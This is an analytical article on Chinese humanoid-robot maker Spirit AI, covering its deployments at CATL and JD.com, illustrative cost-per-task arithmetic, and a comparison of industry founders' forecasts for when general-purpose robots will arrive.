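Reuters gives a success rate of 90 percent for simple tasks in structured living rooms. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 attempts a day would fail 100 times, and if each failure took someone three minutes to deal with, that would add up to five hours. A household robot would attempt far fewer tasks, but its owner would also be less willing to stand by and help.

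At CATL, the developers know the plugs, the sockets, the lighting and where the robot will stand, so they can record demonstrations until they have covered nearly every position the cable takes. They can't do this for homes they haven't seen, so the gap between 90 and 99 percent doesn't measure how much harder homes are.

A robot that is highly reliable at one trained task can also fail when the task changes. One that succeeds in plugging in battery packs 99 times in 100 could fail every time with a laptop charger, because the plug is smaller, the cable is thinner and the socket may be behind a sofa. Gao told Reuters that tasks a robot hasn't seen before remain difficult. The *Open-HumanWAM* experiments suggest that a robot in a familiar scene gains little from large amounts of human video, so the CATL robot might do its job about as well without most of the data that Spirit AI is collecting.

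Adapting the robot to a new battery model would be a better test of the company's claim. Spirit AI offers something that conventional automation doesn't if engineers can do this with an hour of new recordings, but if they need weeks of demonstrations, the customer has mostly replaced programming work with recording work. CATL makes enough kinds of battery pack to easily check Han's target of 95 percent after an hour of fine-tuning.

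### Coffee at JD MALL

JD.com, by contrast, now uses Moz robots to make coffee and demonstrate services in JD MALL stores. Gasgoo's *Spirit AI, JD Group Form Strategic Partnership* reports that the two companies agreed to work together from 2026 through 2029 on customized consumer products, technical integration, deployment and joint marketing. JD.com had increased its stake in Spirit AI before the agreement.

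Making coffee at a store counter is more like the CATL job than like housework, because the machine and the cups can stay in the same places and the robot repeats one sequence. The main difference is the customers, who reach across the counter, change their minds and leave things in the way. Neither company seems to have published a success rate or the number of cups a robot makes in a day, so it is hard to tell how well the robot works.

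JD.com may also want the coffee robot mainly for publicity. The company sells robots, and Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that it formed partnerships with two robot-rental platforms within a month. A robot that makes coffee in one of its stores attracts visitors and advertises a product, so it could be worth the money even if a human barista would be cheaper, which isn't true of a robot at the end of a battery line.

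Spirit AI also has competition at JD.com. In June, JD MALL took on a group of robot "interns," and the ones Gasgoo names came from other companies. Agibot's X2 greeted customers, and a four-legged Unitree robot led them through the store. Agibot's G2 and a Realman robot stocked shelves and made beds. Stocking shelves is one of the jobs Spirit AI wants its newer robot, Moz2, to do.

JD.com's logistics business plans to buy 3 million robots over five years, an average of 600,000 a year. That is about 40 times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, so most of the purchases will probably be simpler warehouse machines. JD.com already develops its own warehouse robots, including some that carry pallets. Even a tiny share of the purchases would benefit Spirit AI, but the plan doesn't commit JD.com to buying any Spirit AI robots.

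### Bosch and Moz2

Bosch's Chinese business signed a cooperation agreement with Spirit AI in the spring, and in June 虎嗅网 listed Bosch with CATL and JD.com among Spirit AI's showcase projects. Neither company seems to have published how many robots Bosch uses, what they do or how often they succeed, so for now Bosch is better described as a partner than as a demonstrated deployment.

Moz2, which Spirit AI showed in Shanghai in July 2026, is at an even earlier stage. Gasgoo describes a robot with 32 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, on a base that drives in any direction. It has folding legs and three-fingered hands, and customers can attach a delivery tray or inspection equipment using magnetic mounts. The company wants it to stock supermarkets, make deliveries in hotels, inspect buildings and guide visitors around exhibitions.

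When Spirit AI launched Moz2, it planned to use the robot only to improve how it interacts with people and to test what customers think of it. Moz2 is supposed to gain Moz1's skills gradually. The company designed Moz2 and its data recorders together so that recorded human movements would transfer directly to the robot. That should reduce the conversion needed, but even with a matching hand, the robot still has to learn how to find an empty place on a crowded shelf.

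A rival, Zerith, was further along in the same market. Lucia (2026) reports in *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part II* that Zerith had wheeled robots in supermarkets in Shenzhen and Hefei by April. In March, three pilot stores with robots opened in Shanghai, and the best sold more than 20,000 yuan of goods in a holiday week. That figure is sales, not profit, and people may have come mainly to see the robots, but Spirit AI has given no equivalent commercial figure for JD MALL.

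### Tens of robots, or several hundred

Reuters reported in September that Spirit AI had tens of Moz1 robots at CATL and JD.com. AInauten's summary of an August Bloomberg interview with Han, *China's Spirit AI bets on smarter robot brains*, puts the number across China at several hundred.

Both numbers may be right, because they cover different groups. Reuters counted robots at two customers. A total for China could also include robots in offices, in other companies' pilots, in research labs and at Spirit AI's own sites. The Bloomberg summary mentions robots that deliver paper and shred documents, and these probably weren't at CATL.

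Tens is the safer estimate of how many robots are doing paid work, because it comes from a news report that names the customers. "Several hundred" is secondhand, and "deployed" can describe both a robot that works three shifts and one that stands in a lobby. Even the higher number would be small compared with Unitree's 5,500 humanoids in 2025, although many of those went to people who wanted to study or display them.

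Even 30 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would record 18,000 hours of data a month, more than a fifth of what Spirit AI needs each month to reach its million-hour target. The Business Times reports that Chinese developers hope access to real-world training data will help them challenge American companies.

But nearly all of those hours would show the same few movements, and Gao thinks that kind of repetition adds little. The failures would be more valuable. At ten failures per robot per day, 30 robots would produce about 300 recordings of failures a day, each from the robot's own body in a real workplace. CATL would have to let Spirit AI use the recordings, and it may not want to share videos of its production line.

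### Orders and cheaper parts

The National Business Daily found in June that Spirit AI had pilot projects rather than large regular orders. Most companies in the sector were unprofitable and depended heavily on pilots and money from industrial investors. Spirit AI doesn't seem to have announced a large order since, or to have published its revenue.

At least some customers are ready to buy robots. Zerith, founded in 2025, had more than 100 million yuan in orders by April 2026. Its wheeled robot costs 199,000 yuan ($29,000), so the orders would cover about 500 robots at that price. Some orders may not lead to deliveries, and large customers may get discounts, but Spirit AI has yet to report similar orders.

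AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line* reports that CATL has also begun using the S1, a robot from Spirit AI's competitor Galbot that can lift 50 kilograms with two arms. The S1 may do heavier jobs that Moz1 can't. CATL also supplies batteries for both robots, so it gains from the spread of humanoids in general and doesn't need to pick one maker.

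Falling hardware prices should make larger orders easier. Tian Feng, the technology analyst, told the National Business Daily that Chinese-made servo motors, which drive a robot's joints, had become more than 40 percent cheaper between 2023 and 2026. The price of a six-axis force sensor fell from over 5,000 yuan to between 1,500 and 2,000. These sensors measure pushes and twists in every direction, so they are especially useful for inserting plugs. He estimated that the hardware for one humanoid had become 100,000 to 200,000 yuan cheaper overall.

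According to the newspaper, that was enough for robots doing repetitive factory work to roughly break even, while robots for homes and shops still took too long to pay for themselves. This makes sense because a factory can use a robot for three shifts a day, but a supermarket that closes at night can't, and a household might need one for only an hour or two.

### What one connection costs

Whether CATL saves money depends on the cost of each successful connection. A simple estimate is

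c = (P/L + M + S) / N,

where P is the robot's price, L is how many years it lasts, M is yearly maintenance, S is the yearly pay of the people who watch over it, and N is the number of successful connections a year. Caixin's digest notes that CATL hadn't disclosed the robot's cost, and the other numbers aren't public either, so the following ones are only an illustration.

Suppose that a robot costs 400,000 yuan, lasts four years and needs 50,000 yuan of maintenance a year. It makes about 300,000 connections a year, and a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year. If one attendant per shift can look after ten robots, each robot's share of the three attendants' pay is 30,000 yuan. The cost per connection is then

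(100,000 + 50,000 + 30,000) / 300,000 = 0.60 yuan.

Three workers making the same number of connections would cost 1 yuan per connection, so the robot saves 40 percent. If the robot failed more often and an attendant could manage only two robots, each robot's share would rise to 150,000 yuan and the cost per connection to 1 yuan, eliminating the saving.

In this example, reliability matters more than cheaper parts. Cutting the robot's price by 200,000 yuan would save about 0.17 yuan per connection, while having one attendant look after ten robots instead of two would save 0.40 yuan.

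## Forecasts of when general-purpose robots will arrive

Spirit AI's valuation of 20 billion yuan depends much more on what its robots might do in the 2030s than on the tens of machines it has at work now. Its founders expect a breakthrough within one to three years, and most of their Chinese competitors give similar dates. But the companies describe the breakthrough in terms borrowed from language models, such as "GPT-3" and "ChatGPT moment," and don't all mean the same thing by them.

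### Gao's dates and Han's

In September 2026, Gao told Reuters that robots would reach a "GPT-3.0" stage around mid-2027, by which he meant that they would attempt whatever someone asked of them in plain language. AsiaOne's version of the story opens with the much stronger claim that robots could complete, not just attempt, most general-purpose tasks as soon as 2027.

Gao expects the first industrial uses within one to two years, and simple jobs in shops and other services in about two years. Robots could take at least eight years to reach homes because data is scarce, according to Reuters, which would put their arrival in 2034 at the earliest.

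Han instead predicts a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. According to AInauten, he told Bloomberg in August that it would come within three years. By November he expected it in one to two years, and described it as the point when robots become usable at a basic level in homes, factories, logistics and shops (金融界's *千寻智能韩峰涛谈具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻* (2026)).

The two founders seem to disagree by at least five years about when robots will arrive in homes. Both could be right if Han means a few early households and Gao means a product that ordinary families buy. Han compares today's best robots to an early form of Level 2 driver assistance, which still requires a person to watch the road constantly.

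Gao also forecast a different milestone from Han, the GPT-3 moment rather than the ChatGPT moment. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version. If robots took as long to get from the first milestone to the second, Gao's date would put their ChatGPT moment at the end of 2029, about a year after the latest date Han gave in November.

### What competitors expect

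Viktor Wang, the founder of the Shanghai startup PsiBot, expects a "GPT-2 moment" in two years (Dina, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*, July 2026). This is probably less optimistic than Han's forecast, although the two sound similar, because GPT-2 was a crude model from 2019. If the GPT-2 moment came in mid-2028 and robots then progressed as fast as language models did, a ChatGPT moment would follow in 2032.

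Other forecasters specify how much a robot should be able to do. *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says* (Baptista, Park and Chen) reports the views of Wang Xingxing, who runs Unitree, and Wang He, who founded Galbot. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the robot-model startup ACE Robotics, gave his forecast to Chen of Reuters. Unitree's Irving Chen gave his in Nikkei Asia's *China’s Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away* (2026). The table converts all these forecasts into calendar dates.

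| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI (September) | Attempts any task asked in plain language | Mid-2027 |
| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI (November) | Basic usability in homes, factories, logistics and shops | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics (August) | "ChatGPT moment" | End of 2027 |
| | Broad commercial use | 2031 to 2032 |
| Wang He, Galbot (August) | 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks without special training | By 2028 |
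| Viktor Wang, PsiBot (July) | "GPT-2 moment" | Mid-2028 |
| Irving Chen, Unitree (July) | "GPT moment" | 2028 to 2031 |
| | Commercial deployment | By 2030 |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree (August) | About 80 percent of tasks in an unfamiliar home, by voice or text command | 2028 to 2029 at the earliest, 2031 to 2036 at the latest |

Opinions vary even more widely among less prominent founders. When the 21st Century Business Herald interviewed more than ten of them in August, some said the turning point had already arrived, and some said Wang Xingxing was too pessimistic.

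Wang Xingxing has changed his forecast considerably. In August 2025, he said the technology could be one to three years away, according to The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025). A year later, he gave two to three years as the best case and up to ten as the worst. In October 2026, he said it might take only one to two years, because GPT-7 could solve the problem outright in 2027. His earliest date therefore moved from August 2026 to August 2028, then back to October 2027 less than two months later.

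The best-known executive in the industry moved his date by almost a year in two months, so mid-2027 is only a rough estimate. He had reason to change it, because new language models had just done surprisingly well at controlling robots.

The forecasters also have money at stake. PsiBot was close to raising nearly $100 million when its founder spoke, and ACE wants to go public as early as the rules permit. Gao Jiyang, who runs Galaxea AI, said in 中国电子报 that people sometimes set their expectations too high because they can't predict progress accurately. He is certain that a downturn will come, and he said a company should raise more money while the market is rising.

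### Attempting, completing and earning

A robot could reach Gao's milestone and still fail most of the time, just as GPT-3 would attempt to answer almost any question but was often wrong. Robots may already meet that standard. In a December interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost, Gao recalled another founder telling him that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed able to do everything when the founder's company tried it on robots. Gao objected that the model was slow and clumsy, but he did not say that it failed to attempt tasks.

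Wang Xingxing's 80 percent is more demanding, but it has at least two meanings. A robot could do four chores out of five perfectly and never manage the fifth. Its owner would soon learn which chores to give it. Or it could do every chore but fail one time in five, in which case the chance of getting through four chores without a failure is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Most people would find the first robot much more useful. Wang has also changed the definition. CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reports that in April he wanted robots to complete 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar environments. A robot that just met this standard and failed every task in the remaining environments would have an overall success rate of 64 percent.

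The American company Figure has run a test that comes fairly close to Wang's. It tried its Helix 2.5 model on three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco and reported complete success in about 56 percent of 420 attempts. The success rate was 67 percent for making beds and 40 percent for tidying living rooms. Figure chose the chores and recruited the households, so the rate for everyday tasks in general would probably be lower.

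An October column in 钛媒体 reports these results but objects to combining different tasks into one success rate. A badly folded towel is still folded, but a screw that needs five degrees of rotation is loose at four and stripped at six. An 80 percent success rate might be tolerable for towels but would be unacceptable for screws.

Han has a different criticism of such scores, which is that they can hide partial progress. In his example of cooking eggs with tomatoes, one robot can only chop, while another can chop, beat the eggs and toss the pan but can't light the stove. Both get zero if the test counts only finished meals. Partial scores would show developers which robot is closer, even though neither can make the meal for its owner.

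Profitability is a separate milestone and could come before general ability. For example, a robot that only plugs cables into battery packs could pay for itself, while a general robot that completes 80 percent of household tasks could still cost too much, especially if someone had to watch it. Wang Xiaogang estimates four to five years between the breakthrough he predicts and broad commercial use. Irving Chen expects trials to dominate through 2027.

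### What GPT-3 had

The comparison with language models encourages people to expect sudden progress. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, most of them already on the internet. Reading that much text aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 25 million hours. The 钛媒体 column puts the world's stock of high-quality physical interaction data at about 500,000 hours, and the minimum for a general robot model at around 10 million hours.

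Words can't be reliably converted into hours of movement, so these numbers show only that the gap is large. Even estimates of how much movement data exists depend on what people count. In August, Wang Xiaogang put the whole industry's total at roughly 100,000 hours, half of what Spirit AI alone had reported in February.

Results from Agibot suggest a similar requirement. When the company increased its robot data from 300 to 30,000 hours, average success on 100 simple tasks, with no demonstrations of those tasks, rose from 17.1 to 44.1 percent. That is 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued in a straight line, reaching 80 percent would take

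30,000 × 10^((80 − 44.1) / 13.5) ≈ 14 million hours.

The trend could easily level off before then, and most household chores are harder than these tasks. But Agibot saw no clear sign of saturation, and 14 million hours is no longer an unrealistic amount of data. Supporters of wearable recording say sensors can supply data on this scale. Wang Xiaogang says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ACE Robotics CEO* (2026) that he expects to accumulate tens of millions of hours within two years by fitting production-line workers with lightweight sensors. If he and others succeed, the quantity of data could stop being the main problem around 2028, about when many of the forecasters expect a breakthrough.

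Those hours may not be enough. Gao told LatePost that knowledge about force and touch transfers poorly from one body to another, since even a child and an adult hold a phone differently. He was explaining why OpenAI would need to design a standard robot and collect data with it, but the same argument limits what Spirit AI can learn from contractors wearing sensors, because their bodies differ from Moz1's. Experiments at other laboratories found that human recordings help, but robots may still need a great deal of practice of their own for delicate work.

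In 2025, Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing said that the industry paid too much attention to data and not enough to models (zhangxinyue (2025), in *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*). A language model receives and produces exact symbols, so almost no information gets lost. A robot adds a small error each time it looks and moves, and often misses its target by the last few millimeters (高 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*). New camera images let it correct some of these errors, but not those the camera can't see, such as a plug slipping inside the gripper.

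GPT-3 was also easier to test than a robot is. A computer can mark thousands of written answers overnight, while a robot being tested on picking up a cup needs someone to put it back after every attempt. When ChatGPT came out, millions of people tried it for free, and most of its mistakes did them no harm. 虎嗅's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026) argues that a free trial on that scale is impossible for robots. Somebody has to build and deliver each machine, and a mistake can break a dish or hurt a person. Recording people with wearable sensors does nothing to remove these obstacles, although robots working in factories would provide some of the missing tests.

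### If OpenAI gets there first

Given what GPT-6 Astra can do, the breakthrough may arrive on time but come from a company other than Spirit AI. Gao says the model shocked him. He had thought of language models as planners that break a job into steps, but Astra can also generate specific movement commands, such as moving a robot's hand six centimeters forward and closing the gripper.

Gao still doubts that Astra can replace models like Spirit's. A movement that takes a person two seconds takes Astra more than ten, because it works out each step in words and code. Gao compares this to Einstein cracking an egg by calculating its center of gravity. He also thinks words can't convey how hard to squeeze the lid of an earphone case. In one outside test that 钛媒体 cites, Astra succeeded at 95 percent of simple grasps but only 10 percent of insertions that required millimeter accuracy.

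Spirit AI may not benefit from these weaknesses for long. Industry insiders told LatePost that OpenAI was buying 20 million hours of robot-training data and designing its own robot. At the wages of Chinese household collectors, $13 to $20 per usable hour, the data would cost $260 million to $400 million, about as much as Spirit AI raised in February or somewhat more. Gao's most aggressive forecast is that within half a year, by around June 2027, large-model companies could release a model that controls a wheeled, two-armed robot fairly well. That is the same time as his "GPT-3.0" stage.

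Han thinks pure software companies will struggle to enter robotics because it combines hardware, physical contact and real-time control. That argument is reasonable for a company that only sells a chatbot, but much weaker for one that builds a robot and buys 20 times as much data as Spirit AI plans to have.

Gao also spoke to Reuters in September about AI risk and American AI companies' calls for a slowdown. A slowdown would affect some of these forecasts more than others. Wang Xingxing's best case depends on GPT-7 arriving in 2027, so a delay to that model would delay his date. Gao relies more on recordings of physical work, which his company could keep collecting, although Spirit's models also build on general vision-language models.

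### Commentators without a robot company

Forecasters who aren't funding a robot company tend to avoid giving dates. In the 虎嗅 analysis, Chen Youwen of the research outlet 智讯智库 expects gradual adoption. Developers would first settle on standard base models, then customers would get packages of skills that work in one factory after another, and the public would notice last. Chen thinks robots won't have a single ChatGPT moment, because ability, cost and adoption would all have to reach a threshold together.

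The columnist at 钛媒体 is more skeptical, arguing that Wang's October forecast treats progress in language models as progress in robots. He says a better planner still lacks information about how slippery a glass is, and factories and hospitals keep the data and standards that a robot would need to learn their work. He also notes that nearly 70 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, or government centers that use robots to collect training data, so few of them were doing ordinary jobs.

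Both writers explain persuasively why adoption will be slow, but their case against a sudden improvement in ability is weaker, since Astra surprised even Gao. A forecast without a date is also hard to prove wrong. Another commentator, in 钛媒体's *具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”，可能不会同一天到来*, suggests a more useful test, which is whether a robot can repeat a task hundreds or thousands of times, do it somewhere new and recover from its own failures.

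### What a delay costs an investor

For Spirit AI's shareholders, the difference between Han's dates and Gao's date for homes is expensive. Suppose again that the company will end up worth either 342 billion yuan or nothing. If investors want a yearly return r and have to wait T years, the chance of success that justifies a price of 20 billion yuan is

p = 20 × (1 + r)^T / 342.

With no waiting, p is about 6 percent. If investors require a return of 25 percent a year, p rises to 11 percent after three years and 35 percent after eight. An investor who expects factories and shops to make the company that valuable by 2029 can therefore accept a low chance of success. One who thinks the value depends on homes, and accepts Gao's forecast of 2034, needs to be far more confident that Spirit AI will be among the winners.
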